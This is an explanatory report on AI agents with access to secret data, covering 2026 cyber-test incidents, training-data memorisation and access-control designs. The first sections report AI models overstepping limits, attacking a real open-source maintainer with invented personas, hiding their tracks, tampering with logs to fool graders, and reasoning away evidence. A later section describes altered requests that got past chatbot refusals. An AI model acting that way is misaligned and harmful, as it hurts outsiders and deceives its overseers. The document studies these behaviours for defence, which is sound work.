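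AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the permitted scope across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included such an action.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute's security team discovered the activity only because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. In the same test, an agent publicly posted its login, and later agents used accounts left behind in this way.

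Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets, which is a fair criticism of the test's design. But the disabled filters better explain how a model could attack than why it deceived a stranger who had no part in the exercise. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

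Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, told Scientific American that people had wrongly lumped the incidents together. OpenAI's agents broke out, Anthropic's and Meta's had a connection by accident, and the British agents had one by design. Martin thought the incidents' common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

### Did the models think it was all a simulation?

If the models mistook real people for characters in an exercise, evidence that those people were real should have stopped them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They cut off the transcript of the attack on the open-source project just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They then had the model's progress summarised, as agents routinely do on long tasks, and edited the summary to include evidence that the maintainer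 was a real person with no link to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued from there, with another program simulating the internet's responses.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers asked it separately whether the attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But it still continued the attack in every run they observed, even with 16 edits.

When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. Still, the direct ban reduced attacks far more than any amount of evidence about who would be hurt. In the 2025 result, too, a ban reduced misconduct but did not end it.

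The researchers also listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest confusion should sometimes produce errors that favour the conclusion that the maintainer was real. In one example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding tool, although a human who uses such a tool would have the same file.

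Anthropic found something similar in the PyPI case when it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the surrounding task. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been during the task. The model could apparently interpret the evidence, but did so less accurately when the correct interpretation would have meant giving up on the task.

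The models' mistaken beliefs probably played some part, particularly for the internal research model, which stopped once it realised that its targets were real. But the model carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns from that transcript, so it may have stopped only by luck. Opus 4.7 is a clearer counterexample because it knew that its target was a real company. It was wrong about having permission, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

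These experiments are limited because they took place in simulations, so a model that called its surroundings fake was right. The problem is worst for GPT-6 Astra, which said in 89% of its runs in a larger British test that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left the model out of their analysis of the July attack.

### Were the models pursuing aims of their own?

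Most of the evidence suggests that the models kept pursuing their assigned task after they should have stopped. Anthropic did not find a model pursuing goals beyond the exercise in any of its incidents. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face to look for answers. Even when OpenAI's models tried to tamper with their own logs, they seem to have been trying to hide cheating from the automated graders, which might have withheld the reward.

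Impossible tasks are only part of the cause, since AISI notes that some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. A more general explanation is that training rewards results regardless of how the model gets them. Järviniemi and colleagues call their evidence for this indirect, because they couldn't inspect how the developers had trained the models.

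The shared notes are the hardest behaviour to explain as ordinary persistence, because an agent gains little for its own task by posting credentials for others. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over from training that rewarded models for working with other agents through an approved tool. This is plausible, and it doesn't require the agents to have had any goal beyond good results. But it means an agent's behaviour can serve purposes its current user never set.

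The best evidence that models have aims of their own is still the 2025 blackmail scenario, in which the prospect of replacement alone led to misconduct in some runs. That was a staged test on older models, and investigators have found nothing comparable in the real intrusions. However, they relied heavily on the reasoning that the models wrote down, which can be incomplete or misleading, and a model with hidden aims might not mention them. The investigations therefore found no sign of independent aims, but they can't rule them out.

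For an institution that gives an agent access to its secrets, the agent's motive matters less than it might seem, because a stolen password is just as useful to an adversary if the agent took it only to finish an assigned task.

### Are newer models safer?

To find out whether the July attack was a freak event, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and gave the agent a chance to attack somebody outside the exercise. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a person or organisation:

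| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Neither model attacked, but the result is more reassuring for Opus 5.5, which held back mainly because it reasoned that an attack would be harmful or against the rules. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

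Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. A model that behaves almost perfectly in one simulation can also do poorly in another. In Anthropic's own reconstruction of the PyPI case, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

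All of these figures come from models that were told to hack something and ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, its standard product instructions and software can cut its models' tendency to compromise outside systems more than 100-fold. If a 100-fold reduction applied to the UK test, where 21% of Mythos 5 runs went wrong, the rate would fall to about two runs in a thousand. The risk to one user would be small, but an institution running thousands of agents would see such failures regularly.

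Agents inside an institution also already hold valid credentials, which the test agents had to work for. If an agent needs a file for a report but can't open the compartment it's in, a well-behaved agent tells the user, but one with the habits seen in these tests might look for another account that can open the file, or for a copy in a backup. Developers can make the better choice easier by giving agents a reliable way to stop and report that a task is blocked. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems only after it tried to abort its task and couldn't.

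## What happens when secret data is used to train a model?

An agent needs an account, a password or a stray copy to open a file in a closed compartment. A model trained on the file may need none of these, because some of the text may already be in its weights.

### The Pentagon's training plan

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, the Pentagon had only let models read such data. Training would make intelligence such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments part of the models themselves. According to a summary of the article by the technology news site The Decoder, the training would take place in secure environments, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearances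 to see it. The Pentagon wanted to test the models on unclassified data first.

MIT Technology Review also reported a warning that a model trained on human intelligence might give an operative's name to a part of the department that has no right to know it.

There appears to be no public report that this training has begun, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't, because the work would be secret. The May agreements don't show whether it has begun either, since a company can deploy a model on a classified network without training it there.

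### How a passage gets into the weights

During training, a program compares the model's prediction of each token in a text with the actual token, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual token more likely next time. Most of these adjustments teach the model general patterns, such as grammar. But for some passages, the adjustments add up until the model can reproduce the text word for word.

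After a model is trained on secret documents, an access list can't control who sees each document's contents, because no separate part of the model holds them. Each document slightly changes many weights, which the model also uses to answer unrelated questions. The institution can decide who may query the model, but anyone who can query it may be able to extract anything it retained from training.

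*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the data in its output. Successful extraction proves memorisation, but a failed attempt doesn't disprove it, since another prompt might work.

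Extraction also depends on chance, because a model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones. The probability of reproducing a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Even if each of 50 tokens has a 90% chance, the whole passage has only about a 0.5% chance:

0.9^50 ≈ 0.005

Cooper and colleagues counted a 50-token passage as extracted if a model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it. They checked this threshold on a novel published after the models' training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage came close to it.

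### How much of a book can come back out?

The researchers tested 14 open models on 200 books. Most models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorised a few almost completely. About 96% of the first Harry Potter novel was extractable from it, and the researchers recovered a nearly perfect copy by giving the model only the opening words. For most of the 200 books, though, less than 2% of the text was extractable from this model.

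Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four of them the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. Where a model refused, the researchers altered the spelling and word order of the request until it complied. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Their best results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

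| Model | Share of the book recovered | Altered requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a fair ranking. Most of the team's experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. These models are from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

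A model that refuses to recite a text may still contain it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned three commercial-scale models on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, training them to expand plot summaries into full text. They then gave the models summaries of other authors' books. The output matched about 49% of the words in those books on average, compared with about 7% for GPT-4o before fine-tuning.

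About three-quarters of the 49% came from matches of only five to nine words, and the total combines 100 attempts at each excerpt. But some unbroken matches ran to more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on computer-generated stories had little effect, which suggests that fine-tuning on the novels revived text the models had retained from their original training.

This matters for a military model because many units might adapt it to their own work. If safety training had taught the model to withhold certain passages, a unit that fine-tuned it for a harmless writing task could cause it to output them again.

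### What makes a secret easier to recover

Repetition has a large effect. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, then prompted the models with the words that came before each one. In one test, they varied the number of copies of the same 50 secrets and fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters each time:

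| Copies of each secret | Secrets recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

The number of copies needed varied a good deal between models. Of two models with about a billion parameters each, one revealed 64% of its secrets when trained on ten copies of each, while the other revealed almost none.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found in *Hubble* that larger models memorise text after fewer copies. They trained models from scratch with made-up biographies added to the training data. For a model with 8 billion parameters, some biographies appeared 16 times among 100 billion tokens of other text. An attacker who already knew most of such a biography could recover the missing details with nearly 100% accuracy, while one who knew only the name did much worse. Memorisation was weaker when the team used five times as much other text.

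The copies don't have to be identical. When Wei and colleagues reworded the biographies each time, the models still revealed personal details. At high levels of repetition, the larger model revealed more to an attacker who knew only the person's name than it had after training on exact copies. An institution that deletes duplicate documents before training would therefore miss a secret that twenty analysts had each described in their own words.

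The form of the training examples can matter more than the number of copies. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a model on bank customers' queries and planted four-digit codes in the answers. They then tested the model on queries without the code and checked where it ranked the correct code among all 10,000 possibilities. When the training queries also contained the code, the model learned to copy it from the query and retained almost nothing. Even after 64 appearances, the typical code ranked below about 4,300th, close to what guessing would give. When the training queries omitted the code, the typical code ranked first after 16 appearances.

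A secret's exposure also depends on what else is in the training data. Planted codes that appeared four times typically ranked about 970th when all the planted codes appeared four times, but first when some others appeared more often. The effect of timing is just as hard to control. Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in training, because their models forgot text that appeared only in the first quarter. Schwarzschild and colleagues found the same pattern when the size of the weight adjustments stayed constant. When the adjustments shrank during training, as is common practice, codes that appeared early were more exposed than later ones.

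### From novels to secret documents

Results on bestsellers overstate the risk to a typical secret document. A famous novel appears all over the internet, but a report on one meeting may exist in a single copy. The researchers also had the books, so they knew how to start a passage and could check the model's output. Someone who asks a military model for an operative's name may get an invented one and have no way to tell.

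Tests with planted secrets are a better guide, and they suggest that a detail mentioned only once is hard to recover. But an operative's cover name may appear in every report from that source. Ten copies were enough to expose most secrets in some small models, and larger models need fewer. The attacker in these tests also had to know the text around the secret, which would be hard for an outsider but fairly easy for an officer who reads similar reports every day.

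An archive of intelligence reports is also tiny compared with the data used to train a model from scratch, so there is less other text to dilute each secret. None of these experiments used classified documents, and the extraction rate for such an archive is unknown. A reasonable working assumption is that a trained model will keep many one-off details safe but reveal some of the repeated ones, which include the names of sources and programmes.

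### What classification should the weights have?

A document takes the marking of its most sensitive part, and the same rule makes sense for a trained model because nobody can list what its weights have retained. A test that extracts no secrets would not justify a lower marking. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that a low reading under one test is not enough evidence of low risk under another. Noor and colleagues tried to predict which secrets would leak, using three standard statistical measures. Given one secret that leaked and one that didn't, the best measure gave the leaked one the higher score only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

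A model trained on Secret and Top Secret data should count as Top Secret and carry the restrictions of every compartment that contributed data. Officials might need to classify it more highly than any of its sources, since individually harmless records can reveal a secret when combined.

This rule could leave the model with very few users. Suppose developers train it on data from ten compartments, each open to 300 people. If only 12 people have access to all ten, only those 12 may use the model. Adding data from an eleventh compartment would make the model more useful but could reduce the number of users further. A single training document that foreign nationals may not see would also prevent the department from sharing the model with allies.

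The same restrictions would apply to every backup, every version saved during training and every model later fine-tuned from the weights. A company could not move the improved weights into its commercial product. The Pentagon plans to keep ownership of the data, but that does not settle who owns the weights, which would combine the company's intellectual property with the government's secrets.

Retiring the model would also be awkward, because reviewers can't read through its weights and release them piece by piece, as they can with an old report. The department would have to keep the weights classified until the last secret in the training data had expired, or destroy every copy.

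This would become a practical problem with a change of supplier, which the Pentagon has just been through. Vincent reported that as the Pentagon moved its classified work away from Anthropic, Emil Michael called its reliance on a single model a mistake and noted that the leading company can change every month. If the Pentagon had trained Anthropic's models on its archive, it would have had to repeat the training with each new supplier and dispose of the old weights.

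### Can training be made safe?

The most reliable remedy is to train a separate model for each compartment, since a model can't reveal data it never received. This is hard to do for people with access to several compartments, because ten compartments allow 1,023 different combinations of access, and each could need its own model. It takes less computing to keep one shared model and train a small add-on for each compartment, which the system loads only for people with access to that compartment. Someone with access to three compartments could query each in turn, but might miss a connection between them.

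Removing names before training is simpler, but software has to find them all. If it caught 99% of a million mentions, 10,000 would remain. Other details can also identify a person, as with the scientists in the partly redacted interviews. Incomplete removal may even increase memorisation. In the OpenAI experiment, models memorised the codes most strongly when the researchers had redacted them from the queries but not from the answers.

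Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. During training, a program caps the influence of each record on the weights and adds random noise. The guarantee is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, D and D′ are training sets that differ by one record, and S is any set of models that training might produce. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, trained at an ε of 2. Since e² is about 7.4, an outcome that has a 1% chance when a particular record is left out could have at most about a 7.4% chance when it is included. The team tested roughly a million samples of the training data and detected no memorisation.

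VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to individual records, each a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count as separate records. If an operative's name appears in ten records, the limit on those records' combined influence rises to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which provides no protection. An institution could treat everything about one operative as a single record, but it would first have to find every passage that mentions them.

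In practice, the method can work better than the guarantee requires. Noor and colleagues applied it at an ε of 5 and recovered none of the planted secrets in 9,600 attempts, even those with 50 copies. The attacks were fairly simple, however, and the models became worse at their other tasks. One task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would be right about a third of the time:

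| Model | Accuracy without differential privacy | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Training with differential privacy protects only the data used in that round. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, the model revealed about 46% of the new secrets that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data.

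Differential privacy has a more basic conflict with intelligence work, because it prevents a model from depending heavily on any one record, and an analyst may want a fact that appears in only one report. On a trivia test, VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, scored 11%, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without it. Gemma 3 also had a newer design, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap.

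Unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, usually through further training. It is attractive because retraining a large model without one document is very expensive. But an institution would have to show that the secret was gone, not just that the model had stopped repeating it. Liu and colleagues found that the original version of Llama 3.1 405B readily reproduced text from books, while the version its developer had trained as a chatbot hardly did so at all. Fine-tuning then brought most of the text back. Their study did not test unlearning, but it shows why a convincing test would include an attempt to recover the secret by fine-tuning.

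### Why retrieval is usually the better choice

Retrieval keeps the secrets in files, so an administrator can withdraw a document the same day, give two officers different results from the same model, and later connect the collection to another company's model. None of the remedies for training on secret data offers all of this. Retrieval still depends on correct permissions, can bring planted instructions into the model's input, and may miss the relevant passage. But an administrator can correct a wrong permission in minutes, whereas removing a secret from the weights may require training a new model.

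Training can still teach skills that retrieval can't, such as interpreting military jargon or writing in a required format. The OpenAI experiment suggests a way to do this with less risk. Models that always had the code in their input during training learned to copy whatever code the researchers supplied, without retaining earlier codes. An institution could train a model to answer from documents in its input, preferably using invented or unclassified examples, and supply the real secrets only through retrieval.

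This result may not extend to every kind of training. The model retained more when it had to decode a disguised version of the code. Training on the raw text of reports is even riskier, because the model has to predict every word, including the names.

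## What should a model be allowed to read, and on whose authority?

Institutions often connect an assistant to their files through one account that can open everything. This is the easiest arrangement to set up because the developer needs only one login and no employee's question fails for lack of access. But the file store will then give the assistant a colleague's disciplinary record whether the person asking is a trainee or the head of personnel.

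Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned against giving AI agents broader access than they need in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). One of their examples is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. In another, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts for convenience. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

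### Three permissions at once

A safer rule is that a model may read a document only if the agent, the user and the task all allow it:

R = A ∩ U ∩ T

A is the set of documents the agent may open, U is the set the requesting user may open, and T is the set the current task covers. R is the set of documents that appear in all three.

Suppose an office labels its 10,000 documents by collection. An officer who handles shipping in the eastern region asks a logistics agent which September shipments were late. To answer, the agent needs September's shipping records and the contracts that set the delivery dates.

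| Collection | Documents | Agent may read | Officer may read | Task covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern shipping records | 1,200 | All | All | 150 |
| Western shipping records | 1,800 | All | None | 200 |
| Supplier contracts | 2,000 | All | All | 40 |
| General policies | 3,000 | All | All | None |
| Personnel files | 1,500 | None | None | None |
| A compartment the officer belongs to | 500 | None | All | None |
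| Total | 10,000 | 8,000 | 6,700 | 390 |

The model may read the 150 eastern records and the 40 contracts, 190 documents in all. Without the officer's limit it could read 390, including 200 western records that the officer has no right to see. Without the task's limit it could read 6,200. Dropping the agent's limit would change nothing for this request, but if somebody also set the task too broadly, the model could also read the 500 compartment documents.

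If a supplier has planted an instruction in one of the contracts, that instruction can make the model search only 190 documents instead of 10,000. The risk of aggregation also falls, because there are about 18,000 possible pairs of documents instead of about 50 million. The rule can't prevent aggregation altogether, since two of the 190 documents might still reveal a secret together.

Most institutions already have lists of what each user may open, and an administrator can set an agent's limits once. Limits for each task are harder to set because they change with every request. The model should not set them after it has read outside text, since an instruction planted in that text could cause it to widen them. Developers can define the limits for common tasks in advance. For unusual tasks, the model could propose limits based only on the officer's request, and ordinary software could enforce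 them once the officer agrees.

The software should also check permissions at every request. The six agencies warn that if a system checks only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. An officer who changes jobs should lose access immediately, even if the agent is halfway through a task.

Whose permissions apply is less obvious when several people or agents are involved. If an agent posts its answer in a channel that five people read, U should contain only documents that all five may open. A report that runs overnight has no user waiting for it, so it needs a named owner and should stop when that person leaves. If the logistics agent requests a figure from a finance agent, it has to pass on the officer's identity, or the finance agent may apply its own wider permissions.

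Common software does not guarantee that the identity is passed on. Many developers connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that MCP lets each developer decide whether to tie a session to an identity, and that many leave out login checks entirely. MCP also has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts. A developer who wants to apply the intersection rule has to build these parts separately.

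### No reading up, no writing down

The intersection rule limits what a model reads, but not where it can write what it has read. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked on this problem for the US Air Force at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor. Their *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) set out a mathematical model of a secure computer, and this work developed into the Bell–LaPadula model, which security specialists still use.

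The model gives every program and every file a label made up of a level and a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments:

(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) if L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

A Secret label with compartments X and Y dominates a Secret label with only X. Neither "Top Secret, no compartments" nor "Secret, compartment X" dominates the other, so an analyst with a Top Secret clearance still can't read a Secret file in a compartment the analyst hasn't joined.

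The model's two main rules are:

- No reading up: a program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's.
- No writing down: a program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's.

The ban on writing down, which Bell and LaPadula called the *-property ("star property"), stops a program from copying a Secret file into an unclassified one. Otherwise, anyone could read the copy without breaking the ban on reading up. The rule blocks the copy whatever the reason for it, so it suits an agent that may be following planted instructions.

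In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell (1974) refined the model by giving each program a current level, which can be lower than its user's clearance. A program may read files at or below its current level and add to files at or above it. It may both read and change a file only if the file is at exactly that level.

Suppose an agent answers a Secret user in the morning and an unclassified user in the afternoon. The morning session runs at Secret, so the agent may read Secret and unclassified files but may write only to places labelled Secret or higher. The system therefore has to start a new unclassified session for the afternoon user, where the agent may not read Secret files because they are above the session's level.

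If the agent keeps notes on past conversations, its notes from the morning may include a Secret shipping date, which it could still reveal in the afternoon session without opening a Secret file. The institution therefore has to label the notes, chat histories, logs and temporary files, and keep the Secret ones out of the afternoon session. Both sessions can use the same weights only if nobody trained the model on classified data.

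If the unclassified user comes first, the agent may carry its notes up to the Secret session without breaking either rule. But those notes could include an instruction planted in an unclassified document. Bell–LaPadula would stop the agent from sending Secret files down to the unclassified session, but it protects only secrecy, so it wouldn't stop the instruction from making the agent give bad advice or damage those files.

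The rules can also help outside government. The NSA describes MCP tools for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Users gave the tools blanket access to their private and public repositories, so a malicious tool could copy private content into a public repository. Checking each permission separately would not have stopped the copying, because the users were allowed to read the private repository and write to the public one. The ban on writing down would have stopped it, if "private" counts as the higher level.

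Strict rules make ordinary work awkward. An officer in a Secret session can't email an uncleared colleague about lunch, because the software can't verify that the message is harmless. The officer has to open an unclassified session to send it. Bell allowed exemptions from the ban on writing to lower classification levels, but only for programs shown not to pass secrets down. No language model meets that standard today, so a person or a much simpler program has to approve the release. If the whole session has a single label, everything an agent writes becomes Secret once it has read one Secret paragraph. Tracking labels through the computation would be more precise.

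Data can also leak through side effects other than files, known as covert channels. Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that these access controls do not cover them. For example, if a shared server answers faster when it has recently processed the same text, an unclassified user might be able to test whether someone else had asked about a particular operation.

### When the user's permissions are wrong

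The intersection rule also depends on accurate records of what each user may open. In many companies these records are wrong, and Microsoft 365 Copilot has made the errors easier to find. Finnegan (2024) reported in *Microsoft moves to stop M365 Copilot from ‘oversharing’ data* that many customers had a major problem when Copilot showed employees confidential information.

Microsoft lists several common causes of overly broad permissions. An employee may create a sharing link for one colleague that also works for others. Somebody may open a whole site to the built-in group "Everyone except external users". A folder may also stop inheriting its library's permissions, so a much wider group can open a folder inside a restricted library.

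Companies have little reason to publicise such disclosures, so most of the evidence about their scale comes from surveys. Concentric AI, which sells data-security software, found that 16% of business-critical data was overshared in the average Microsoft 365 system, according to Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* reports another of its findings. Concentric AI benefits from alarming numbers, and Copilot did not necessarily show the records it could open to the wrong people. But Microsoft (2025), which has less reason to exaggerate, told its partners that accidental access to confidential data often forces IT departments to slow or pause a Copilot deployment.

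A company may also be unable to find out afterwards what its assistant disclosed. An entry in the OECD's AI incident database, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), reports that a flaw let users reach sensitive files through Copilot without leaving an audit record. Microsoft fixed the flaw but did not tell customers that their logs might be incomplete. A clean log from before the fix is therefore weak evidence that nobody misused Copilot.

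Repairing the permissions is slow. Microsoft sells a tool that can check about a million sites and report which files are open to large groups, but the owner of each site still has to decide who needs access. Deleting old files is easier. The organisations in Concentric AI's survey held an average of almost seven million records more than ten years old, along with 10 million duplicates.

The other two limits provide some protection in the meantime. If somebody in the example office accidentally opened the 1,500 personnel files to everyone, the files would enter U. The logistics agent still couldn't read them, because they are outside both A and T. A general assistant with no limits of its own would make them available to the whole office.

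Switching to another company's assistant does not avoid the problem, because business assistants generally rely on the same user permissions. Microsoft explains that some outside services also copy files into their own index to speed up searches. The institution then has a second copy to protect, and when it withdraws someone's access to the original, it has to make sure that person also loses access to the copy.

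### Separate networks and gateways

Labels and access lists protect data only if the software that enforces them works. Governments therefore also keep data at different classification levels on separate networks, each with its own model and documents. Even if an administrator sets the wrong permission on a Secret file, nobody on the unclassified network can open it. But separate networks do not protect one compartment from another on the same network, or stop an officer from retyping a Secret paragraph on an unclassified network.

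Each additional network needs its own hardware, administrators and copy of the model, which staff have to update separately. A user on the Secret network may also miss a useful unclassified document because nobody has copied it there.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) explains that a cross-domain solution connects networks that follow different security policies. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), distinguishes gateways that carry data in one direction from those that carry it in both. A one-way gateway can bring public documents up to a Secret network without letting a model on that network send anything back through it, but those documents can still contain planted instructions.

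A two-way gateway lets staff release finished work to the lower network, so it has to inspect everything sent there. Software can check for markings and banned file types, but an agent's summary may restate a Secret fact in new words without any marking, so a person may have to read it. If each summary takes five minutes to review and agents produce 500 a day, the institution needs six reviewers working seven hours a day.

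Such gateways are also difficult to build. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) groups its systems into domains by the highest marking they hold, and its *Rule 9* warns that connecting them "can be very complex". The NCSC has published a new framework intended to make the technology easier to adopt, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*.

Removing internet access blocks the easiest way for an outsider to collect stolen data, although a colleague on the same network can still receive it and staff can still carry it out. The model also loses web search and online software libraries, and staff have to bring in every update by hand. An agent that needs internet access should reach only an approved list of sites, through a gateway that the institution monitors. EchoLeak showed that data can leave through an approved site, so someone has to maintain the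 list and check how each site would handle a request.

### Limiting each agent

The controls on an individual agent are cheaper than a new network, but each leaves a considerable gap:

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | One stolen key opening every agent's files; actions that nobody can trace to a particular agent | A correctly identified agent that has too much access | Creating, reviewing and closing an account for each agent |
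| Short-lived credentials | Use of a leaked password weeks later | Misuse while the task is still running | A service that issues credentials on demand, and changes to old software that accepts only fixed passwords |
| Read-only access by default | Deleted records, altered code and edited logs | Disclosure of anything the agent can read | Staff time to make changes the agent could have made |
| Human approval for sending and exporting | Transfers that nobody has seen | Disclosure on the user's own screen; approval by people who do not read the request | A reviewer's time for every transfer |

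A separate identity for each agent also lets an institution shut down one without disturbing the others. The six agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents and denying access to any agent not on it. The work grows with the number of agents, and Jones (2026), in *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents*, reported a warning that existing systems can't keep track of the growing number of non-human identities. If an institution has 100,000 agents and spends ten minutes reviewing each one every quarter, it needs about 35 full-time staff for the reviews alone.

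Credentials that expire when a task ends help most when a leak goes unnoticed, as one reportedly did for two months after the Accenture contractor shared a login with an agent. They help much less against an agent that misuses its access during the task, so the six agencies also recommend breaking a task into smaller parts and withdrawing extra permissions as soon as each part is finished.

The agencies illustrate the danger of write access with an agent that installs security updates and can change files throughout the company. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the evidence because its permissions allow it to. Read-only access would prevent the deletion, but then someone else would have to install the updates. A better compromise is to let the agent change only the software it maintains.

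The term "read-only" can also be misleading, because a program must send a request to read a web page, and the address in that request can carry data out, as it did in EchoLeak. Developers therefore need to restrict web requests as a form of sending, even if the tool is labeled read-only.

The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as sending data out of the network or deleting important records. They advise that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval. But most developers in Anthropic's test approved an obviously dangerous command, so an approval screen should show the recipient and the exact data so that the reviewer has something specific to judge.

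An approval can also become out of date. The NSA warns that the supplier of an approved MCP tool can often change what the tool does, or what data it reads, without asking the user again. In one demonstration, a tool's instructions were harmless when the user installed it but later became malicious and exposed the user's WhatsApp messages. To prevent this, an institution can approve a particular version of a tool and require a new review for every update.

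### What governments advise

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the six agencies' guidance on 1 May 2026. The agencies advise organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

On the same day, the Department of War announced its agreements to run commercial AI on classified networks. The NSA, which is part of that department, helped write the guidance. Because the guidance covers agents, the agreements can be consistent with it if the models only answer questions, but are harder to reconcile with it if the models also take actions.

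Britain's NCSC summarised the guidance in May. It recommended giving agents the minimum access they need for the shortest possible time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. It also advised organisations against deploying agents whose actions they can't understand, monitor or contain.

The NCSC published more practical advice on 20 August, after the summer's incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will replace this advice. The NCSC recommends several layers of isolation because an agent might get through one of them, the technology news site DIGIT reported. The strongest option is to run the agent on dedicated hardware.

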